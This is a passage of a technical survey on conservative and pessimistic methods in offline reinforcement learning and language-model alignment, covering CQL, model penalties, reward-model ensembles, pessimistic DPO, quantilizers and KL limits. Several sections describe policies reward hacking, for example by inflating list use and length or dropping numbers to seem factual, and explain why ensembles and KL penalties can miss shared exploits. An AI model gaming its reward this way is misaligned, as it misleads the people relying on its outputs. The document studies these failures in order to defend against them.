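Xiao and colleagues dispute the claim that pessimism has a unique theoretical justification. They study rules that score an action by its average reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the action was tried. A rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if α is zero, and optimistic if α is positive. They prove that every α from −√(2 log(k/δ)) to +√(2 log(k/δ)) achieves nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss, if δ is set suitably. That loss depends on the least-tried action, which might be the best or the worst, and the log can't be used to determine which.

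No rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. Pessimism does well if the log contains many observations of at least one good action. If the log instead has many observations of every bad action and few of the good ones, optimism does well because it picks an action the behavior policy rarely tried. The second situation is less common. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plentiful data and the others have one observation each, the loss bound for pessimism is lower than the one for optimism at least 99.6% of the time. With only two actions, this guarantee falls to 50%.

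The same paper defends pessimism using a criterion that divides the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if the best action were already known. Under this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. The criterion favors pessimism to some extent by construction, since it discounts large losses when the log contains little information about the best action. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, accept that pessimism may have no special role in general, but find it effective for the narrower purpose of guaranteeing good results relative to any policy that the data cover well.

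These results all measure lost reward. The comparison changes when there is a limit on harm, since with an optimistic estimate of harm, an action could pass the limit merely because nobody had tried it.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build pessimism into the training of the Q-function, without estimating uncertainty. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the usual loss:

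α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]).

The first average is over actions from a distribution μ that follows the current policy, and the second is over actions in the log. Minimizing the term lowers Q-values for actions the policy favors and raises them for actions in the log. The weight α sets the term's strength.

A simpler version leaves out the second average. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, this version gives a lower bound on the value of every action at the states in the log. The full version gives a lower bound only on the policy's average value in each state, so it can overestimate the value of individual actions.

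Suppose that in a one-step problem the log contains action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the new policy picks each half the time. With unlimited data, CQL changes an action's estimated value by −α(π/π_β − 1), where π and π_β are the action's probabilities under the new policy and in the log. This change is +0.44α for A and −4α for B. The policy's estimated average value falls by 1.78α, so it is conservative, but the estimate for A is too high. A designer who used these estimates to approve single actions would have no guarantee for A.

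Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with true returns on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The full version of CQL underestimated the policy's value by 43, 11 and 7 points, and the simpler version by 151, 23 and 157. They also tested a common safeguard, which takes the lowest prediction from several Q-networks. With two networks, this method overestimated the value by millions on two of the datasets and by 26 trillion on the third. With 20 networks, its estimates were still too high by between about 2,500 and 885,000.

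CQL also produced better policies, most clearly on logs that mixed good and bad behavior. On a Hopper log that combined random and expert behavior, CQL scored 110.5 and the best earlier method in the comparison scored 11.1, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

The proofs cover tables of values, linear models and some neural networks under special assumptions. Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work. The guarantee during training also requires the policy to change slowly compared with the Q-function, because CQL lowers the values of actions that the recent policy favored. The experiments used a much lower learning rate for the policy than for the Q-function.

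The penalty in CQL depends on how far the policy departs from the mix of actions in the log, and for a fixed α it doesn't shrink as data accumulate. This can make CQL too conservative when much of the log is poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random actions into expert data for two simulated robots, and CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. Buckman and colleagues predict a similar weakness in methods that penalize distance from the logged behavior, because extra random data make these methods imitate worse behavior. A penalty based on uncertainty would still let the policy follow the expert examples.

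### Penalties on a learned model of the world

Model-based methods first train a network to predict the next state, then let the policy practice inside that model. The policy can now try actions that are missing from the log, but it may find actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. *MOPO* (2020) deals with this by reducing the reward at each simulated step to

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

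where r̂ is the estimated reward, u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u really bounds the error and λ is large enough, the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by at most 2λ times the model uncertainty that the optimal policy encounters, a bound that *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) states as a formula.

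*MOReL* (2020) draws a sharp boundary between known and unknown state-action pairs. A simulated episode that enters an unknown pair moves to a permanent HALT state with a large negative reward, so the policy cannot benefit from rewards predicted beyond the boundary. To find unknown pairs, MOReL trains several models and compares their predictions. A pair counts as unknown if the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

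A recent variant, from *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends the simulated episode in unreliable regions and gives zero reward from then on. Whether this is pessimistic depends on the scale of the rewards. If ordinary steps give negative rewards, the policy can get a higher return by ending the episode early, so the designer needs to give a negative reward in unreliable regions, as in MOReL.

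Both guarantees depend on an error that nobody can compute. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the ideal penalty is the distance between the learned model and the true one, which is unknown. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts, which *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes as a heuristic. A network can predict a small standard deviation and still be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such methods as typically measuring disagreement among the networks. Disagreement better reflects missing data, but it is also small where all the networks make the same mistake.

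A poor uncertainty measure can also make a method too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO should improve safely on the logged behavior if its uncertainty is well calibrated and λ is well chosen. In practice, MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the log contains expert data.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that MOPO and MOReL both assume the reward function is known. Their penalties address errors in predicting the next state, which leaves a further gap for safety. If a learned cost model scores a harmful state as harmless, the dynamics model may still predict that state perfectly, and then no penalty applies.

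### When a better model makes the policy worse

If model errors cause these methods to fail, a perfect model should prevent the failure. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping everything else the same. All these methods' penalties then become zero, because the model has no error to penalize. They ran six seeds on each of nine data sets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and compared the scores with those of MOBILE, the strongest existing method, under a learned model. On Hopper data that mixed medium and expert behavior, the score fell from 112.6 with the learned model to 6.1 with the true simulator. On the equivalent data for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it fell from 115.2 to 7.7. Scores for a third robot, HalfCheetah, fell much less, by 0 to 22%.

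The cause was the short length of the simulated episodes. To stop model errors from building up, these methods start each episode from a logged state and simulate only a few steps. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can be reached only on the last step. They appear in the update as s′, so their values affect other estimates, but never as s, so training never corrects their own values. Those values can be arbitrarily high, so the policy learns to reach these states, and the errors spread to the rest of the Q-function.

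False rewards from the model cannot explain the Q-values seen in training with a learned model. Those values would have required rewards of around 100 million per step, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional test with a perfect model, the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of states, and this solved the problem completely.

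Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Their method, RAVL, trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest prediction in each update. With the true simulator, it scored 107.2 on the Hopper data and 103.5 on the Walker2d data.

RAVL's safeguard is close to the one that failed badly in the CQL experiments, but RAVL adds a term that keeps the Q-functions diverse. Its training data also include the current policy's own actions, so only the states at the edge are unfamiliar. The benchmark's learned models are also very accurate. Sims and colleagues expect that designers may need both kinds of penalty where model errors are larger.

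A conservative proxy can therefore pass its tests for a reason its designers don't know about. An upgrade that reduces the error they had in mind may remove the protection.

### Conservative models for design

Design tasks raise the same problem without a sequence of decisions. An engineer trains a model on the measured scores of past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, and uses it to search for a better design. Gradient ascent readily finds designs whose scores the model overestimates. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) adapts the CQL idea. During training, the method runs gradient ascent from recorded designs, lowers the model's scores for the designs it reaches, and raises the model's scores for the recorded ones.

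This prepares the model for only one kind of search. A longer search, or one that starts elsewhere, can reach designs whose scores were never lowered during training. The safety margin therefore depends on the number and size of the search steps, and increasing them after training weakens it.

### Learning safe behavior from a log

Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on total cost, where cost measures harm such as collisions. The system must underestimate reward and overestimate cost. Applying CQL to the cost without changing its sign would underestimate cost and make unfamiliar actions look harmless. With a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action has been tried, an action that caused no harm in four trials has an estimated cost of 0.5. If the limit is 0.05, the action needs 400 harmless trials before the system may use it.

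*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reverses the sign of the CQL term to train a critic that overestimates the chance of catastrophic failure. The system learns online, and before it acts it rejects any action the critic scores above a threshold. As in CQL, the guarantee holds on average over the policy's actions, but the threshold applies to one action at a time, so the critic can still score a particular dangerous action too low.

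*Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) describes a fully offline method that trains a cost function to give high values to actions unlike those in the logged data. When the method updates its reward estimates, it counts future reward only from actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. If the cost function wrongly puts an unsafe action within the limit, the updates count that action's reward and push the policy toward it. If the cost estimates are too high almost everywhere, the updates exclude nearly all future reward, and the policy has little to learn from.

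Both failures appear in tests on DSRL, a benchmark built from 38 data sets for simulated robots and cars and described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Methods based on Q-learning swung between breaking the cost limit and giving up most of the reward. Simply imitating the safe episodes in the log kept to the limit more reliably but earned modest rewards.

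## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties on learned rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the safety margin can depend on how often an action appears in the log. Counting doesn't work for a chatbot, because it almost never writes the same long answer twice. Developers can instead train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same task and lower an answer's score when the models give it different scores.

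### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose J reward models give an answer the scores r₁, …, r_J. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three combined scores:

- the mean, m = (r₁ + … + r_J)/J
- the minimum, min(r₁, …, r_J)
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, m − λs², where s² = Σ(r_j − m)²/(J − 1) and λ sets the degree of caution.

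Suppose three models score answer A at 9, 9 and 3, and answer B at 6, 5 and 4.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 5 | A |
| Minimum | 3 | 4 | B |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 5.8 | 4.9 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1 | 4.5 | B |

The cautious rules avoid a mistake if the first two models score A too high, but they reject the better answer if the third model scores A too low. For a harm score, where higher is worse, the designer instead takes the maximum or adds the variance.

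In the last row, the variance penalty lowers A's score to 1, although no model scored it below 3. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that with five models the estimate's relative error is about 71%.

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can fail when the models' scores have different baselines. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. If one model scores every answer five points lower than the others, it will nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble behaves almost like that model alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small term to the training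 loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

### Five pretraining runs, 25 reward models

Coste and colleagues used synthetic preference labels and ensembles of three to ten models. According to Afrin and Shihab, the cautious rules substantially reduced overoptimization, especially when the labels were noisy.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing news summaries consistent with the article.

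The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data, but they differed more on the answers that a search selects. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on the first two tasks.

The team built ensembles of five from these models and used them for best-of-n selection. A larger reward model compared the selected Reddit summaries with summaries from the starting policy. At the largest size, summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

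Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed because reward models from the same pretraining run tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers. The answer that one model scored highest also got high scores from other models in its pretraining run, but significantly lower scores from models in other runs. Fine-tuning with a new seed changes too little of what the model has already learned to remove these shared mistakes.

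Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n did. The larger model's score then fell in some runs while the training reward kept rising. This was most common with single reward models and also happened with many of the fine-tuning ensembles. With the pretraining ensembles, it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size. A second evaluator, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the first. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble can therefore miss some reward hacking.

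The combination rule mattered much less than the choice of models. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

### Exploits that every model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also found changes in the policies' writing that ensembles failed to prevent. In the preference data for the helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% when the assistant was trained with the ensemble or with any of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences.

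Policies trained for factual consistency, by contrast, learned to write shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could contradict the article. All the ensemble members rewarded this, and ensembles brought only small gains on this task.

In each case the models had learned a similar association from the data and extended it in the same direction. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between models change the result. But a policy can move far from that boundary, to answers where all the models make the same error and so disagree little.

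### How many independent judges?

Afrin and Shihab give a mathematical account of this limit. They call each scoring model a judge, and in the simplest case they split judge j's error on an answer into two parts:

e_j = c + u_j.

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for every judge, and u_j is specific to judge j. A common preference for lists would be part of c. Suppose every judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The mean score then has the error ē = (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. The variance of the sum contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

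Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²]/J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the real ensemble:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges.

| Judges | Typical error of the mean, ρ = 0 | Typical error of the mean, ρ = 0.5 | Effective judges, ρ = 0.5 |
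|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50σ | 0.79σ | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.74σ | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.71σ | 1.98 |

The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example, however many the designer adds. The Gaussian search margin shrinks in proportion to the typical error, so ten such judges reduce the margin by only 26%. Even that reduction assumes that the errors have thin tails. The correlation describes average behavior, and a search may find a rare answer on which all the judges are badly wrong.

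### Why agreement is weak evidence

The variance penalty depends only on differences between the judges' scores, and the shared error cancels out of those differences. The average value of s² is therefore Var(u), the variance of the judge-specific errors. Averaging the scores already divides this variance by J, so the penalty responds directly to errors that averaging reduces and not to the shared error that remains.

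Disagreement could still help if judges tend to disagree on the unfamiliar answers they jointly overrate, but the evidence for this is weak. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only loosely related to its actual error. The ensemble's members all came from one pretrained language model.

In general, no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If five judges all score an answer at 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with every judge overrating it by five points. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by taking any function of the answer that averages zero, adding it to the true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error. This changes the shared error but none of the scores.

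To detect shared error, the designer needs an anchor, a separate measure of quality such as an exact check of a math answer. If the anchor has random noise with variance τ², comparing every judge with it adds τ² to the apparent shared error. The designer can remove this distortion by using two anchors with independent errors, computing the judges' errors against each one separately, and taking the covariance between the two sets, in which the anchors' noise averages out. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, this method was within 0.002 of the correct value at every noise level.

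With real models, independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the two anchors tended to rank answers in opposite orders, so they could not both be good measures of quality.

### Audits with real models

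In an audit, Afrin and Shihab combined up to four reward models from three families and used a held-out reward model to measure quality. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates from one small language model, using four reward models instead of one reduced the average overrating of the selected candidate from 1.19 to 0.80. The quality lost by not selecting the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62. Results were similar with a second language model.

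The figure of 1.5 could be too low or too high. Noise in the held-out model counts as shared error and lowers the estimate, while any mistakes that model shares with the judges go undetected and raise it. Afrin and Shihab also cite a study by Kohli (2026) of a different kind of panel, in which nine leading language models from seven families gave discrete verdicts. Kohli estimated that the nine were worth about two independent votes.

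A second audit used math problems with known answers, so it didn't need a model to measure quality. It tested all 31 combinations of five judges on 32 candidate answers per problem. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from all five judges gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, while a perfect selector would have managed about 37%. The five-judge mean did 2.8 percentage points better than single judges on average, and it overrated the answers it chose by less. The minimum and the variance penalty each picked a correct answer on 10.8% of problems, too small a gain over the mean to distinguish from chance with 120 test problems. The model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

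The same audit produced a certified limit on the overrating, using exact answers as one anchor. The limit was valid but too loose to be useful, because with 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful certificate would need around 100,000 pairs.

### A theorem that averaging works

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) studies a policy that exactly maximizes the average score of n reward models minus a KL penalty. It proves that, as n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Using a hundred times as many reward models would therefore reduce the bound on the gap tenfold.

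The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that their average over that distribution equals the true reward for every answer. Retraining on the same data with new random seeds may satisfy the first assumption, since each run's deviation from the average run can be independent. It will not satisfy the second if every run learns from the data to overrate lists. Averaging more runs then brings the score closer to that of the average run, which includes the bonus for lists. In the notation above, the 1/√n rate applies to u, while c stays the same.

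Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. To reduce the bias, a designer has to change what the models share, such as the preference data or the pretraining. The Reddit results suggest that even new pretraining seeds make some difference.

### Distributions instead of single scores

An ensemble is one way to represent uncertainty about a reward. Another is a distributional reward model, which assigns each prompt-answer pair a probability distribution over rewards. For example, a Bayesian last layer gives each answer a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, without the need to train several networks.

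Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious score from such a distribution. They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution p with a worse one, Q, and pays a price β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The cautious score is the lowest value of

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p),

which works out to

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The three rules for ensembles are limits or approximations of this formula. When β is very large, the adversary can barely change the distribution, and the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest reward, and the score approaches the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

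In the earlier example, β = 1 gives answer A a score of 4.1 and answer B a score of 4.7. This score never falls below the lowest score in the ensemble, whereas the variance-penalized score with the matching λ of 0.5 can. The two methods differ here because the three scores for A are far from normally distributed.

This bound ranges over alternative reward distributions for a single answer. It has no stated probability of being correct, because that probability depends on whether p is accurate. The cautious score will be inflated if p is narrow and centered on an inflated score, which will happen when all the evidence behind p has the same bias.

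### Pessimistic best-of-n selection

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply a statistical lower bound to best-of-n selection. Their reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes for each answer. The training method also estimates how reliably different groups of people pick the better answer. Among the n candidates, the selection rule takes the one with the highest value of

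r̂ − q√(φᵀSφ/N),

where r̂ is the estimated reward, φ is the answer's feature vector, S is the estimated covariance matrix for the weights, and N is the number of comparisons in the training data. The penalty is larger for answers whose features the comparisons measured poorly.

The multiplier q determines what the bound covers. An ordinary 95% interval, with q = 1.96, is only pointwise. Covering 128 candidates drawn without using the reward model requires a q of about 3.4. A uniform bound over every possible answer, the kind Liu and colleagues use in their proof, requires about 46 with the experiment's 2,048 features. All three assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

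The experiment used 805 prompts with up to 128 answers each, and a larger reward model scored the selected answers. The pessimistic rule scored between 0.7% and 2.2% higher than ordinary best-of-n at all five values of n. But it did almost nothing to reduce overoptimization, since the score under both rules was highest at n = 40 and about 17% lower at n = 128.

### Pessimistic DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to penalize, but its policy implies a reward for each answer, equal to β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use this to build a pessimistic ensemble called PEPO. They split the preference pairs into L separate subsets and train one policy on each. PEPO corrects the policies' probabilities to put them on a common scale, takes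 the lowest one for each answer, and rescales the results to sum to one. An answer must therefore be fairly likely under all the policies to remain likely in the combination.

Under this rule, if the numbers of prompts and answers are finite and the ensemble is large enough, the implied reward is a lower bound on the true reward for every prompt and answer at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Both rewards are measured relative to the average answer in the data. The required number of policies is 3.5 log(XA²/δ), rounded up, where X is the number of prompts and A is the number of answers. For 1,000 prompts, 100 answers and a 5% risk of failure, this is 67 policies.

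The main experiments used two or three policies. They also combined the policies one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, because sampling from the exact combination was slower. The theorem therefore does not cover these experiments, although the results were good. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and leveled off. PEPO's best win rate was 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other pessimistic methods. On two of the models, using more policies made the results worse because each had less data.

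The proof assumes that people's choices follow the true reward apart from random noise. Splitting the data then gives each policy different noise, and taking the minimum guards against that noise. If the people who ranked the answers consistently favored confidently wrong ones, every subset would contain the same bias and the bound would not correct it.

### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

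Shared exploits often take a policy far from its usual answers, so a designer could penalize that distance directly. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector meant to keep only what predicts human preference. During reinforcement learning, they subtract from the reward a multiple of

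D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)),

where s is the answer's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the starting policy's answers. D is the distance from a typical answer, scaled by how much the starting policy's answers normally vary in that direction. Answers that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were much farther away than normal ones. The penalty can therefore catch an exploit that every judge would overrate, provided that its vector is unusual. It also charges good answers that differ from what the starting policy would write.

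GPT-4 judged the resulting policies against policies trained on ensembles. With Llama 2, on prompts testing harmlessness, the distance penalty beat the ensemble mean in 57.2% of cases, lost in 10.5%, and tied in the rest. The minimum was the strongest of the three ensemble rules in that test, losing to the distance penalty in 51.3% of cases and winning in 14.9%. With a Mistral model, the mean was the strongest ensemble rule.

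On the Llama 2 harmlessness prompts, a single reward model with an ordinary KL penalty did better against the new method than any of the ensembles did, losing 42.8% and winning 16.1%. On the helpfulness prompts it did worse than all of them, losing 66.3% and winning 9.6%.

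## Limits on how far the policy may move from a trusted one

Ensembles and pessimistic estimates work only if their designers can tell where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Limiting how far the policy moves from a trusted one doesn't require that knowledge. If the trusted policy rarely does harm and the optimized policy stays close to it, harm stays rare even when the proxy is badly wrong. How rare it stays depends heavily on how the designer measures closeness.

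Let h(y) be the true harm of answer y, which is never negative, and let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which optimization changes the answer's probability. The new policy's average harm is

E_π[h] = E_ref[w h],

an average over the reference policy's own answers, weighted by w. Average harm can therefore rise a lot only if w is large on harmful answers.

### Sampling from the top fraction

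The simplest limit caps w directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's possible answers by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q. Answers in that fraction become 1/q times as likely, and the others never appear. Since w is at most 1/q,

E_π[h] ≤ E_ref[h]/q.

Sampling from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the reference policy's expected harm, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The proof makes no assumption about the proxy, so the bound holds even if the proxy gives its highest scores to the most harmful answers.

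Some ordinary search methods have the same guarantee. If a filter accepts one draft in a thousand and the model redrafts until one passes, expected harm can grow by a factor of at most 1,000. Best-of-n selection can multiply expected harm by at most n, because the selected draft's harm cannot exceed the total harm of all n drafts. Best-of-n can stay within this cap without giving up much reward, though it requires writing n drafts for every answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to that maximum, while PPO and GRPO fell well short.

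*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when a quantilizer is the best choice. Suppose the true value of an answer is its proxy score minus a hidden loss, and this loss averages k under the reference policy. A quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q. Any policy that makes some answer more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does could lose more than k/q on average, because the whole hidden loss could fall on that one answer.

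A smaller q raises the proxy score but also the possible hidden cost. If proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one and k is 0.01, sampling from the top 10% guarantees a true value about 1.7 above the average proxy score. Sampling from the top 3% raises that guarantee to about 1.9, but sampling from the top 1% lowers it back to about 1.7.

The guarantee requires the designer to count harm separately from benefit. If hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad, the reference policy's successes may offset its disasters on average, and the quantilizer may select only the disasters. Carey proves that in that case only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

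The bound also applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and the reference policy takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. The reference policy then causes the disaster once in a million runs, but a quantilizer that picks each step separately from the top 1% could cause it every time. Ranking and sampling complete runs would again limit the risk to 100 times that of the reference policy, but the designer would need many complete runs to choose from.

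Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per task. In all three, reinforcement learning on the proxy reward produced a policy that gamed the reward, and quantilizers did better than that policy. On Hopper, one of the control tasks, sampling from the top 1% also clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other control task and on pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

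Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), does not expect the benefits of limiting the amount of optimization to outweigh the drawbacks, because such limits restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. A quantilizer has this drawback because it restricts all unusual answers equally, including unusually good ones.

### One rare event under three limits

A designer can also limit the average size of w, which lets a few answers become much likelier. The chi-squared divergence is

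χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²].

Since w − 1 averages zero under the reference policy, the change in average harm is

E_π[h] − E_ref[h] = E_ref[(w − 1)(h − E_ref[h])] ≤ √(χ² Var_ref(h)).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If harm is a single event with probability p under the reference policy, its variance is p(1 − p), so its probability under the new policy is at most p + √(χ²p(1 − p)).

For a KL limit of K nats, sort all answers into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. Sorting can only lower the divergence, so if the event has probability a under the new policy,

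a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The largest a that satisfies this is the bound.

| Limit | Highest probability if p is one in a million | Highest probability if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| χ² of 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| χ² of 99 | 1% | 0.03% |
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

In a million conversations, the reference policy would cause the first event about once, the quantilizer up to 100 times, and a policy within 1 nat of the reference up to 95,000 times. A policy can reach the chi-squared and KL figures by making the event more likely and reducing the probability of every other outcome by the same proportion.

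The KL figures are so poor because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of w. Raising a rare event's probability from p to a adds roughly a log(a/p) nats, so making a one-in-a-million event certain takes only 13.8 nats, and a one-in-a-billion event only 20.7. The chi-squared divergence averages w itself, so an answer that has become 10,000 times more likely enters the average as 10,000 instead of 9.2.

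A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a KL divergence of up to 4.6 nats, but it guarantees that the one-in-a-million event happens at most one time in 10,000. A KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow that event up to 38% of the time. The quantilizer is safer at the same KL because it must spread its extra probability evenly over the whole top 1%. A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.0004 nats to give the same guarantee.

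These are worst cases, and training reaches them only if the proxy rewards the event. But the proxy's error need not be large. With the KL penalty from RLHF and β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million event makes up more than half of the policy's answers once the reward model scores it 1.4 points above everything else.

### Heavy-tailed errors

KL penalties have another weakness when the proxy's errors can be extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

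Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could copy the reference policy except for one answer in a thousand, where it chooses an answer with an error above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to the average score, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.02 nats. Choosing errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of one, an average error of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

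Such a policy gets a very high score but is no more useful than the reference policy, so the proxy is not worth optimizing in this extreme case. The KL limit still keeps the extra harm small, as long as the harm of any one answer is bounded, because the policy behaves differently only once in 100,000 answers. Kwa and colleagues expect a similar loss of usefulness when training aims for a fixed, larger KL divergence.

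They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring text against the larger model. A policy that used the best text it found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 13.35 nats. The divergence would be that large because the reference policy gave that text a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A KL limit can therefore protect well against exploits that depend on gibberish. It offers much less protection against fluent harmful answers, whose combined probability may be low but not nearly that low.

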